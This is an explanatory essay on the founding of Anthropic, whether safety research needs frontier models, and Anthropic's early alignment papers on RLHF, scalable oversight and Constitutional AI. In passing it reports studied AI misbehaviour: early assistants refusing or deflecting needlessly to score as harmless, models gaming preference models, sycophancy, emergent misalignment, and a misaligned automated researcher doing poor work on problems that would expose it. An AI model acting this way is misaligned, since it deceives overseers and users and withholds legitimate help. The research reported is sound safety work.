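In March 2020 Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing. In his review, Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of using bureaucracy to get her way. Altman had read the review beforehand and called it "tough but fair". She rebutted it point by point, and the argument got so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

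Towards the end of the year, Altman went to Dario Amodei's house and asked him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board and did not have to work with Brockman. Neither condition concerned scaling or any particular safety measure. Reporting to the board might have let him protect safety decisions from Altman, but it would also have given him more power.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. Market companies, like OpenAI, hoped to improve the world by selling products that benefit people. Public-good companies would study safety and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal company was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. This fits what the group had told OpenAI about doing more research and less product development, so this part of the founders' explanation does not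 depend on what they said after leaving.

The seven founders left first. Others soon followed, and the Journal counts nearly a dozen besides the Amodeis.

### What the Musk lawsuit added

In court, Altman denied the general charge of dishonesty. Musk had sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Helen Toner, a former board member. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," Altman said, according to Fortune (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but it was deciding Musk's claims, so the verdict does little to explain why seven other people resigned in 2020.

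Sutskever's evidence is more useful, because he believed in scaling and did not leave with the others. In 2023 he sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Amodei had written in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Farrow and Marantz report that Sutskever and Amodei were never close friends, so their agreement is some evidence. But when lawyers questioned Sutskever in October 2025, he admitted that much of his material came from Murati and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. Several of the incidents the lawyers asked about took place long after the Amodeis left.

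Sutskever also testified in the same deposition that Anthropic was at first excited about merging with OpenAI after the board fired Altman in 2023, as Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Amodei might have ended up running the combined company. Considering a return would make sense if Altman had been the main reason for leaving, but it would make equal sense if Amodei had wanted to be in charge all along.

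### Did belief in scaling cause the break?

Sutskever, Altman and Brockman all supported scaling and stayed at OpenAI. Hao reports that when Amodei proposed training GPT-3 at full size, Sutskever wanted to test his own ideas about scaling up transformers, Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible.

In the interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Amodei remembered more resistance from both staff and leaders. He is probably right about the staff, because Hao also found that many researchers doubted his plan for GPT-3. His account of the leaders is less convincing. Sutskever needed no persuading, because he had helped inspire Amodei's own belief in scaling. Altman and Brockman are harder to judge, since someone can support an enormous model for attention or as a bold bet without believing that scaling leads to general intelligence.

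Altman's November 2019 email is better evidence for the founders' explanation than any of their interviews. It implies that OpenAI was still backing several approaches and that Amodei had been disparaging some of them. This matches his 2022 complaint about pursuing a focused bet within a larger organisation. Belief in scaling therefore probably did cause friction over how much of OpenAI's effort should go into one approach.

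The friction over scaling should have been easing by the end of 2020, because GPT-3 had worked and OpenAI had built its first product on it. When asked in a February 2026 interview whether OpenAI had also believed in scaling laws, Amodei replied, "Well, yeah — we succeeded." By his own account, he had won the argument about scaling and left because of a disagreement about how to do it responsibly.

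The belief explains the timing much better. One of the people who left told Hao that the scaling laws meant the requirements for training frontier models would keep rising, so anyone who wanted to leave and build one was "on a clock". Based on Gwern's estimate of GPT-3's cost, a model trained with a hundred times as much compute would have cost about $500 million. The chance to start a competing laboratory lasted longer than they feared, at least for the very rich, since Musk was able to start xAI in 2023. But in 2020, a group that expected to lose that chance had a good reason not to spend another year arguing with Altman.

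The group's belief in scaling also explains why they founded a company that would train large models. In 2022 Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that such models were almost part of the infrastructure, like a computing cluster or an office, and that the safety work done on top of them was what mattered. Researchers who shared his distrust of Altman but thought small models were enough for safety research could have moved to a university.

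Belief in scaling may have made it harder for Anthropic's founders to tolerate working for bosses they distrusted, because they thought OpenAI might build one of the most consequential technologies in history, perhaps soon. The belief did not make leaving inevitable, since Sutskever shared it and stayed for years after they left.

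## Does AI safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it exists largely because safety researchers need to work on frontier models, those among the most generally capable of their time.

### The argument

Set out in order, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. AI systems that match people at most intellectual work may arrive soon, and nobody knows how to train them to behave well reliably.
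2. Safety researchers learn quickly only by experimenting on real systems. Theorists working alone may fix on problems that never arise and miss others that do.
3. Small models are a poor substitute in these experiments, because large models are qualitatively different.
4. Some of the experiments require control over a model's parameters and training, which a paying customer doesn't have.
5. Safety researchers therefore need an institution that has large models and also puts safety first.
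6. Their research is worth the risk that building such models will speed up a dangerous technology.

Anthropic gave four more specific reasons for distrusting small models:

- Many of the most serious dangers might arise only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Its examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides.
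- Researchers worried about future models need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models.

A researcher who needs a large model may not need the largest one. If a method starts to work at 20 billion parameters, researchers can study it in a model of that size, even when some company has one with 500 billion. And a researcher who does need the largest model may not need to build it, because its owner could provide access.

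Most of Anthropic's reasons support only the claim that safety research needs large models. Its main reason for needing the largest ones is the worry about near-human systems. The claim that a safety group must build its own models rests mostly on a footnote, where Anthropic says that API access is not enough for work on interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's argument also depends on the unstated premise that no existing laboratory would put safety first. OpenAI and Google already had large models in 2021. If the founders had trusted either company's leaders, they could have accepted everything in the list and still had no reason to start another company. Their case for a new company therefore depends on their quarrel with Altman as well as their beliefs about large models.

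### Do large models differ in kind?

Anthropic had published its evidence for such a difference a year earlier, in a paper whose authors included all seven founders. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasted the smooth fall in a model's loss with the unpredictability of its specific abilities. It compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than conditions on any one day.

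Their clearest example was GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition, which rose from under 1 percent in models with fewer than 6 billion parameters to 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at full size. On the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25 percent, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30 percent, and the full model with 280 billion scored 60. In a third, less impressive example, the share of programs that worked, among those Google's models wrote to solve a given problem, rose from 6 percent at 68 billion parameters to 13 percent at 138 billion.

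Ganguli and colleagues also warned that developers may not know what a model can do until someone happens to try the right input. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found ways to make it discuss any topic. Harmful abilities could also appear abruptly or go unnoticed, and a study of small models might not reveal them.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) set the standard definition of emergent abilities, which includes the condition that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. Its appendix lists 137 examples.

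Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the suddenness comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability *p*<sup>5</sup>, and the average number of wrong tokens is 5 × (1 − *p*).

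| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

A researcher who marks only perfect answers as correct sees almost nothing and then a leap. One who counts wrong tokens sees steady improvement in the same model. (The tokens in a real answer are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, but they found the approximation close enough to reproduce the published curves in outline.)

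The same calculation explains much of GPT-3's leap in addition. If every sum had a three-digit answer and each digit were a separate guess, an accuracy below 1 percent on whole answers would mean below 22 percent on each digit. An accuracy of 8 percent would mean 43 percent on each digit, and 80 percent would mean 93 percent. That is a great improvement, but it looks fairly steady over a roughly thirtyfold increase in model size.

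Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the leaps disappeared. When they gave the models many more questions, even the smallest did better than chance, which a short test could not have detected. They also reviewed the emergent abilities that other researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92 percent of these abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that bigger models perform better, but he saw no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts.

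Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that this did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out in their survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that some tasks, including French-to-English translation, show a leap even under scoring that gives partial credit. They also doubt that counting wrong tokens is a good way to measure arithmetic. For example, the sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 is wrong by 7,000 but has made only one small mistake by this measure.

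This example does not refute Schaeffer and colleagues, who asked whether progress is gradual, not whether the answers are useful. But usefulness is what matters for safety. Someone attacking a computer system gains little from a program that fails because of one wrong line, so a danger may well arrive as suddenly as the strictest score suggests. Their result is still encouraging because it implies that researchers could see some dangers coming by measuring partial success in smaller models, though they would first have to think of the dangerous task and write a test for it.

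Two later studies suggest that size itself is less important. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematics problems, every model did no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. For the exam questions, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, so the scoring rule does not explain it.

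Models with the same loss also did about equally well, whatever their size. A small model can reach a given loss if its developer trains it on enough text, so the abilities that Anthropic associated with large models may depend on how well a model is trained rather than its size. The result has only been shown for models up to 32 billion parameters and a few open families. The value of 2.2 applies only to that text and way of splitting it into tokens.

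Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suspected that emergent capabilities depend partly on luck. They made 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters, replaced parts of each copy's upper layers with different random numbers, and retrained them. When 10 percent of the training text came from multiple-choice exams, the copies split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it never learned to answer in the required format, and the other did at least as well as guessing. With a model three times as large, all the copies learned the format.

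So each model either had the skill or didn't, and larger models were more likely to acquire it. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so if a small one fails by chance and the next succeeds, their graph shows a leap that a second set of models might not repeat. Answering in the right format is a modest skill, and these models were partly rebuilt rather than trained from scratch. But the split remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, so scoring alone doesn't explain it either.

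The evidence for a sharp transition at a particular model size is therefore weak. Berti and colleagues describe other researchers' re-analysis of several thousand public models, which found no such transition on any of 12 tests. Anthropic's argument does not require one, though, because a safety method that relies on an ability will fail on a model that lacks it, whether larger models acquire the ability gradually or all at once.

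Suddenness matters more to whether the research is worth the risk, and there it counts partly against Anthropic. If dangerous abilities appear without warning, a laboratory that trains a larger model to study them may be the first to create them. One could conclude that researchers should learn to explain the abilities that appeared from one existing model to the next before they train a larger one.

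### Findings that depended on size

The best case for large models comes from *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a model would give less biased answers if simply told to. The study used eight Anthropic models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same human feedback. A typical question describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a cab on Uber and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The description does not contain the answer, so a model that answers "the grandfather" is relying on a stereotype.

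Without further instructions, the larger models were more biased. When the largest model was told to avoid stereotypes and prompted to think first about how to do so, its bias score fell by 84 percent. The ability to reduce bias when instructed appeared at 22 billion parameters and generally grew stronger with size. Researchers with only small models would have seen bias worsen with scale and would have had no reason to think that an instruction could reverse the trend.

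The largest model sometimes overcorrected. In a test about admitting students to a law course, it favoured white applicants over Black ones by 3 percent without instructions. When told to ignore race and to think first, it favoured Black applicants by 7 percent. Overcorrection was also more common in larger models, so a laboratory that tried the method only on small ones would have missed both the benefit and the side effect.

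*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) found the same ability in a model with far fewer than 22 billion parameters. It repeated some of the tests on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Microsoft's Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters, showed the ability and did better on some of the questions than a model with 70 billion. A model with 1 billion parameters got worse when told to avoid bias, and two smaller ones could not answer in the right format.

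There was still a minimum size, but it was about a sixth of what Anthropic had reported the year before. Liu and colleagues credit Phi-3's safety training. Their comparison is less controlled than Anthropic's, because no open family of models covered the whole range of sizes and they had to combine models from several developers. Microsoft also trained Phi-3 partly on text written by larger models, so a small model may be good enough for research today because someone had already built a larger one.

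Results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, are similar. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write large numbers of test questions, including some in which a user states an opinion and then asks for the model's view. They found sycophancy increased with size in models of up to 52 billion parameters. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied three of these tests to Google's PaLM models. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 percent from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by a further 10.0 percent from 62 billion to 540 billion.

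Most of the increase therefore came well below the largest size. The type of training mattered at least as much as size. Teaching the 8-billion-parameter model to follow instructions made it 26.0 percent more likely to repeat the user's opinion, a bigger effect than making it almost eight times larger. Wei and colleagues also noted that ChatGPT and Google's Bard showed little sycophancy in preliminary tests, so the trend did not hold for every large model.

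Model size mattered more for the remedy than for the problem. Wei and colleagues trained the models further on examples in which a statement's truth did not depend on the user's opinion of it. They then tested the models on false sums, such as one plus one is 956,446, presented by a user who said he was a professor of mathematics and believed them. Before the extra training, models of every size tended to agree with him. Afterwards, the models with 62 billion parameters or more rejected nearly all the false sums, but the one with 8 billion accepted every one. The smaller model may have been unable to distinguish the true training statements from the false ones, in which case the examples could not teach it to put truth before the user's opinion.

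A researcher with only the smallest model might have abandoned a method that works. This is good evidence for Anthropic's point that researchers must see how methods change with scale. It is not evidence that they need the largest model, because 62 billion parameters were enough and the extra training at that size took only 90 minutes on 64 chips. The extra training for the largest model took six hours on 512 chips, about 32 times as much chip time.

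### What small models can show

Some disturbing behaviour is easy to produce in small models. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general. Researchers outside the big laboratories reported the effect in early 2025, after training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and finding that it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Others have since reproduced it in much smaller open models.

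Such experiments cost very little by the field's standards. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods (2026)* used training runs that each took between 20 and 75 minutes on a single GPU. To save computing, the researchers used the common method of training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. They could then retrain the misaligned models on good examples to study whether the damage was reversible. A university group can afford hundreds of these runs, so it can vary the data, the task and the model one at a time.

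Researchers can train small models repeatedly, which is especially useful if Zhao and colleagues are right about the role of chance. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers deliberately produced several kinds of misaligned model. They trained each model of between 7 and 20 billion parameters five times, with different random starting points. At 70 billion they could afford only one attempt, so they could not tell how much of the result was due to chance. Frontier models are far more expensive still, and a developer that trains only one can't know whether a second would have turned out the same.

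Small models may even be suitable for studying sudden change. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reported abrupt shifts that appeared simultaneously in several continuous measurements, and concluded that the models had really reorganised. If that is right, a laboratory could study how abrupt changes happen without training a model large enough to be dangerous.

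Anthropic considered small models the safer choice for studying some of the most dangerous questions, and it never claimed that all safety research needs large ones. It planned to deliberately train harmful traits into small models, so that researchers could study the traits where they could do little damage and measure how they changed with scale. It said it did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm.

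A weakness of this approach is that a trait planted by researchers may differ from one that develops unnoticed during ordinary training, so a remedy for the first could fail on the second. Studies of deception are particularly likely to depend on model size, because a model needs a fairly good grasp of its situation before it can mislead anyone about it. Researchers can use small models to show that a failure is possible and to develop tests for it, but someone still has to run those tests on the large models that people use.

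### Other routes

Paul Christiano took scaling seriously but chose almost the opposite approach from Anthropic's founders. He had worked with Amodei on learning from human feedback, and he left OpenAI at about the same time as they did. In 2021 he started the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that at first worked mainly on theory. He looked for training methods that would work even in the worst case, and rejected a method if he could describe a plausible situation in which it would fail.

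One of the centre's research problems is how to train an AI system to report the information it has. In the centre's example, the system guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of a camera, the footage looks fine even though the diamond is gone. The system might have information about the theft, but the people training it see only the footage, so they could end up rewarding it for reports that merely look right.

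This thought experiment doesn't require a frontier model, and the system in it can be more capable than any that exists. That helps in studying dangers that might appear only near human level, which Anthropic can't study experimentally until models reach that level. But a thought experiment cannot show whether real training would produce such a system. Anthropic said that theory had a place in safety research but that it can mislead. As an example, it said that many researchers had long assumed on theoretical grounds that neural networks might get stuck during training and fail to learn, which turned out to be much less of a problem than they had feared.

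Other researchers did safety research on large models without having to found a company. Wei and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind, and their largest model had three times as many parameters as the largest in Anthropic's bias study. But researchers at large companies depend on their employer's priorities. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both of the team's leaders had left.

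OpenAI's record supports the founders' view that safety researchers need bosses who care about safety. It does not show that founding a new laboratory solves the problem, because Anthropic also has to divide its computing power between research and customers. But at Anthropic the founders could decide how to divide it, which they could not do at OpenAI.

Outside researchers with API access have achieved more than Anthropic's footnote might suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues made their case against emergence by querying GPT-3. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o through a service that OpenAI sold to customers, and the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before its release. Outsiders may not need to own a model to measure what it does, or even to do some kinds of fine-tuning.

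The footnote is right about interpretability, since a customer who sees only a model's answers cannot study the computations inside it. Access also depends on what a company chooses to offer. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the GPT family because they could query it, but for other companies' models they had to rely on already published results or answers.

Independent access matters most when researchers need to convince other people that a model is dangerous. Anthropic is probably right that governments would take evidence from a large model more seriously than evidence from a small one. But people have reason to doubt a company that sells AI when it describes the dangers of its own models. In 2019, critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 for publicity. Anthropic seems to have recognised this problem, because it said it planned to let an outside organisation evaluate its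 models. To produce evidence that persuades outsiders, the developer must have a large model, but someone else should probably test it.

### What changed between 2021 and 2026?

The founders' argument was strongest in early 2021, when OpenAI had not released GPT-3's parameters and no open model came close to it. Researchers studying whether a language model could recognise its own biases used GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and Google's T5, with up to 11 billion. Both are smaller than the models in which Ganguli and colleagues later found self-correction. A group that had left OpenAI had to build a model of GPT-3's size, or join another company that had one, if it wanted to train such a model with human feedback or study its internals.

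That changed quickly. Du and colleagues point out that LLaMA-13B, which Meta released to researchers in 2023, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute and about a thirteenth of the parameters. A university could now run a model with abilities that had once required the largest model. By 2026 the best open models were only months behind the frontier, and anyone with enough hardware could fine-tune them, apply reinforcement learning or study their internal workings. Anthropic had said in its footnote that a safety group had to do these three kinds of research on its own models.

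A developer still has some advantages. It can train a series of models that differ only in size, which is the cleanest way to test how a safety method scales. Liu and colleagues could not find such a series among open models. A developer can also change how a model is trained from the start, instead of correcting a finished one, and it has far more computing power than a research group that can manage only one run at 70 billion parameters.

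The remaining gap of several months matters if new dangers appear first in the newest models. Outsiders who have to wait for an open model of the same quality may discover a problem only after millions of people have used the closed one. A developer can study its model before anyone else gets it, as Anthropic did with the first Claude. It loses this head start if a rival releases a similar model in the meantime, so it has to stay ahead of its rivals. Critics answer that staying ahead speeds up the race between developers.

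By 2026 frontier models had also become good enough to do some of the safety research, which gave researchers a reason to want them besides studying them. Anthropic began to experiment with automated alignment researchers, AI models that work on alignment problems, and Claude was already writing most of the company's code. Anthropic had expected something like this in 2023, when it wrote that making models more honest and easier to correct would allow them to help with alignment research.

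As a research assistant, the best model available is likely to be much more useful than one from a year earlier, even if the experiments it runs are on small models. A safety group that can use only older models might fall behind the companies whose systems it hopes to make safe. But researchers who need a model only as an assistant don't need access to its internals, so they could do much of this work using Claude through the API. The developer would still have the advantage of using unreleased models and running as many copies as its computers allow.

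Automated research also makes some of the original dangers more pressing. People have to check the results, but a model may produce convincing mistakes faster than they can read its work. A misaligned model could also do poor work on the problems that would expose it. Trust in an automated researcher therefore depends on safety tests of that particular model, and only the developer can run all of them before the model starts work.

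## How did the belief in scaling shape Anthropic's first alignment research?

In the March 2022 Future of Life Institute podcast, Daniela Amodei said that training large models was the "central pillar" of Anthropic's research, with a "helix of safety research" wrapped around every project. When Anthropic trained a language model, some staff studied what happened inside it and others used human feedback to improve its answers. Others examined its effects on society, or tried to predict which properties would appear at which model size.

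Dario Amodei wanted to use the language models of 2022 as a laboratory and have ideas ready before the dangers of more powerful systems became serious. He said that the models would respond to anything, that they already contained more knowledge than he had about subjects such as cricket, and that nobody could predict their responses. He expected more powerful systems to share these properties.

He also wanted several methods that failed in different ways. If two methods each catch 90 percent of bad outputs and their failures are independent, only 1 percent get past both. But two methods that rely on the same people's judgement would probably miss many of the same mistakes, so more than 1 percent would get past both.

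Amodei accepted that future systems might have a very different design, but he thought conceptual research would suit such systems no better than his experiments would. He bet that transformer language models, with reinforcement learning and other additions, would not have to change much. This is probably where the belief in scaling influenced the plan most, because a group that expected another design to replace language models would have had less reason to spend its first years learning how to make them behave well.

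### The helpful, honest and harmless assistant

In December 2021, Anthropic published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). It argued that researchers who can work on a problem directly should do so unless they have a good reason not to. Alignment researchers used to have such a reason, because no general and highly capable AI systems existed. Askell and colleagues thought this reason no longer applied now that there were large language models.

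Askell and colleagues called an AI system aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful system attempts the task, asks for missing information and suggests a better approach if the request is ill-informed. An honest one gives accurate information, is right 80 percent of the time when it claims 80 percent confidence, and does not claim abilities it lacks, such as booking a flight. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when someone asks for help building a bomb. Askell and colleagues also admitted that all three criteria were somewhat subjective.

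The experiments resembled a scaling-law study. Askell and colleagues trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. They trained every model on 400 billion tokens, or nearly eight per parameter for the largest, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. The researchers could then test a method on all seven to see whether it worked better or worse as models grew.

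Anthropic's researchers started with prompting, the simplest method. They wrote 14 fictional conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words long in total, and placed them before each user's message. Amodei later described the approach as "a collection of all the dumbest stuff we can think of". To test it, they wrote about 200 pairs of responses and checked whether the models ranked the better one in each pair higher.

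The prompt helped larger models more. Larger models also got better at choosing harmless responses, even though none of the 14 conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. Larger models produced more toxic text without the prompt, but toxicity appeared to fall with model size when the prompt was used.

Askell and colleagues also looked for an "alignment tax", a loss of ability caused by making a model better behaved. On Python programming problems, the prompt made the small models worse but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters slightly better. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it made models of every size slightly worse.

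The researchers then compared imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, with preference modelling, in which it sees a better and a worse example and learns to give the better one a higher score. Preference modelling did much better when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries of an article, and its advantage tended to grow with model size. It had little advantage when answers were either right or wrong. This supported using human preferences to train an assistant, since the quality of most replies is a matter of degree.

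One result suggested that human judgement might soon become a problem. Contractors chatted with pairs of models and chose the more helpful and honest reply. The models' ratings rose steadily with size from 197 million parameters to 13 billion, then hardly changed at 52 billion. Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the contractors, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. The largest model may also have been no better at the ordinary requests people gave it. But if Askell and colleagues were right, some raters could no longer tell which model was better.

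### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The next paper used the preference models to train an assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) appeared that April. Its version of RLHF works as follows:

1. A person chats with a language model, which offers two replies at each turn, and chooses the better one. To collect examples of harm, other conversations ask the person to provoke the model and choose the worse reply.
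2. The researchers train a preference model to predict these choices. It gives each reply a score, *r*, and the predicted chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e<sup>*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub></sup>). If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If A is one point ahead, it is 73 percent.
3. The assistant writes replies to a large collection of prompts, and the preference model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The researchers subtract a small penalty if the assistant's replies become very different from those of the original model.
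4. People compare replies from the improved assistant, and the researchers use the new data to train another preference model and another assistant. They did this roughly once a week for about five weeks.

Anthropic collected about 160,000 comparisons, mostly using its 52-billion-parameter models. The contractors' choices were fairly noisy. In a sample, Anthropic's researchers agreed with them only about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

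Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made small models considerably worse at tests of general knowledge, reasoning and reading. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on these tests when given no worked examples, and did about as well as before when given some. In a footnote, the researchers warned that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones.

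They may have overstated how much size alone mattered. The preference models were trained almost entirely on replies from the largest models, so replies from small models were less like their training data. Bai and colleagues found small models harder to train for this reason, which may also explain some of the tax. The result for large models doesn't depend on this explanation, and it was good news for anyone who hoped companies would adopt safety methods voluntarily.

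Bai and colleagues also looked for regularities like the scaling laws. For much of the training, the assistant's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of a measure of how far it had moved from the original model. Models of different sizes followed nearly parallel lines. If this held generally, researchers could train a small model to estimate how well a larger one would do, as the founders had done with loss at OpenAI.

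With more RLHF training, an assistant can learn to get high scores from the preference model without giving responses that people prefer. To measure this, the researchers split their data in half and trained a preference model on each half, then used one to train an assistant and the other to check the results. The two models gave similar scores until the assistant had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model used in training scored it too highly. Larger preference models were harder to exploit.

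Early assistants also recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. They could easily score high on harmlessness by refusing or deflecting. The contractors had picked the most harmful replies in those conversations, so the data showed the assistant what to avoid but not how to refuse thoughtfully.

The most serious limitation was that the people giving feedback could miss the model's mistakes. Contractors often preferred replies with web links that did not work. When a user asked about the origin of the word "gaol", the assistant gave a plausible answer with small mistakes that most readers would miss. Bai and colleagues concluded that once a model's errors become subtle enough, people giving feedback stop penalising them. Those who expected much larger models within a few years had reason to take this seriously, because more capable models might make errors that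 nobody on the team could spot.

### Supervising a model that knows more than its users

All seven founders co-authored *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), published that November. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems in a way that still works when they are better than people at the task. It is hard to study in advance because researchers can't tell whether the supervision worked if nobody can judge the answers.

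In 2021, Ajeya Cotra had proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts. Once they are satisfied, the experts check the results.

Bowman and colleagues use medical advice as an example. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, along with a great deal of outdated and false information. If people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice, they would be doing what everyone may have to do with more capable systems. In such an experiment, doctors could catch the participants' mistakes before anyone was hurt.

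Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version. People answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained by RLHF. Some questions came from the MMLU exams. Others came from a test called QuALITY and were about a 5,000-word story that participants had only five minutes to consult.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
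| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did about 10 points better than the model did alone, so they can't have simply copied its answers. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic. Some asked about each possible answer in a fresh conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. In the story test, they asked the model for quotations they could look up.

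The experiment had only five people for each test. Bowman and colleagues excluded the best person from each group, who had scored 84 percent on MMLU or 89 percent on QuALITY without any help. This was reasonable because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but it made the model's help look more useful. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which nobody supervising a superhuman system would have.

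Overconfidence was a bigger problem. On MMLU, answers given the maximum confidence of 99 percent by the combined vote were right only 81 percent of the time. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible. Bowman and colleagues did not think chatting with a model would be enough to supervise more capable ones. They hoped to use the same design to test stronger methods, such as debate.

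### Constitutional AI

A month later, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described how a model could do much of the supervising. People still judged which replies were helpful, but no longer labelled which were harmful. Instead, the researchers wrote a short list of principles in ordinary English, which they called a constitution.

In the first stage, the model corrects its own answers:

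1. A model trained only to be helpful receives a request meant to provoke harm. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. An instruction asks the model to say what is harmful about its answer. It replies that hacking a neighbour's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. Another instruction asks it to rewrite the answer. The new version advises against hacking the wifi. The model critiques and revises each answer four times, with a randomly chosen principle each time.
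4. The researchers train a fresh model on the revised answers, together with ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage is like RLHF, except that an AI system judges harmlessness:

1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful request.
2. A second model, called the feedback model, reads both answers and a principle. One principle asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities it gives the two answers become the label.
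3. The researchers train a preference model on these labels and on human judgements of helpfulness. They use its scores to train the assistant by reinforcement learning.

Each stage used 16 principles. The first stage used about 183,000 harmful requests, most of them written by a model, and the second produced one AI comparison for each request. The earlier RLHF paper had only about 44,000 human comparisons for harm, so AI feedback gave Anthropic roughly four times as many without paying anyone to judge them.

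Bai and colleagues wanted supervision that would still work when AI systems matched or exceeded human abilities. On 438 test questions about which of two answers was better, language models became more accurate as they grew, especially if they reasoned step by step first. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would rival preference models trained on human choices. This made AI feedback attractive to people who believed in scaling, because they could expect larger models to become better judges while human raters stayed about the same.

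The paper added two conditions. The supervising model must keep up with the abilities of the model it supervises, and it must stay aligned with what people intend. Scaling might meet the first condition but does not guarantee the second. If both models have the same flaw, the supervisor may approve of it in the other.

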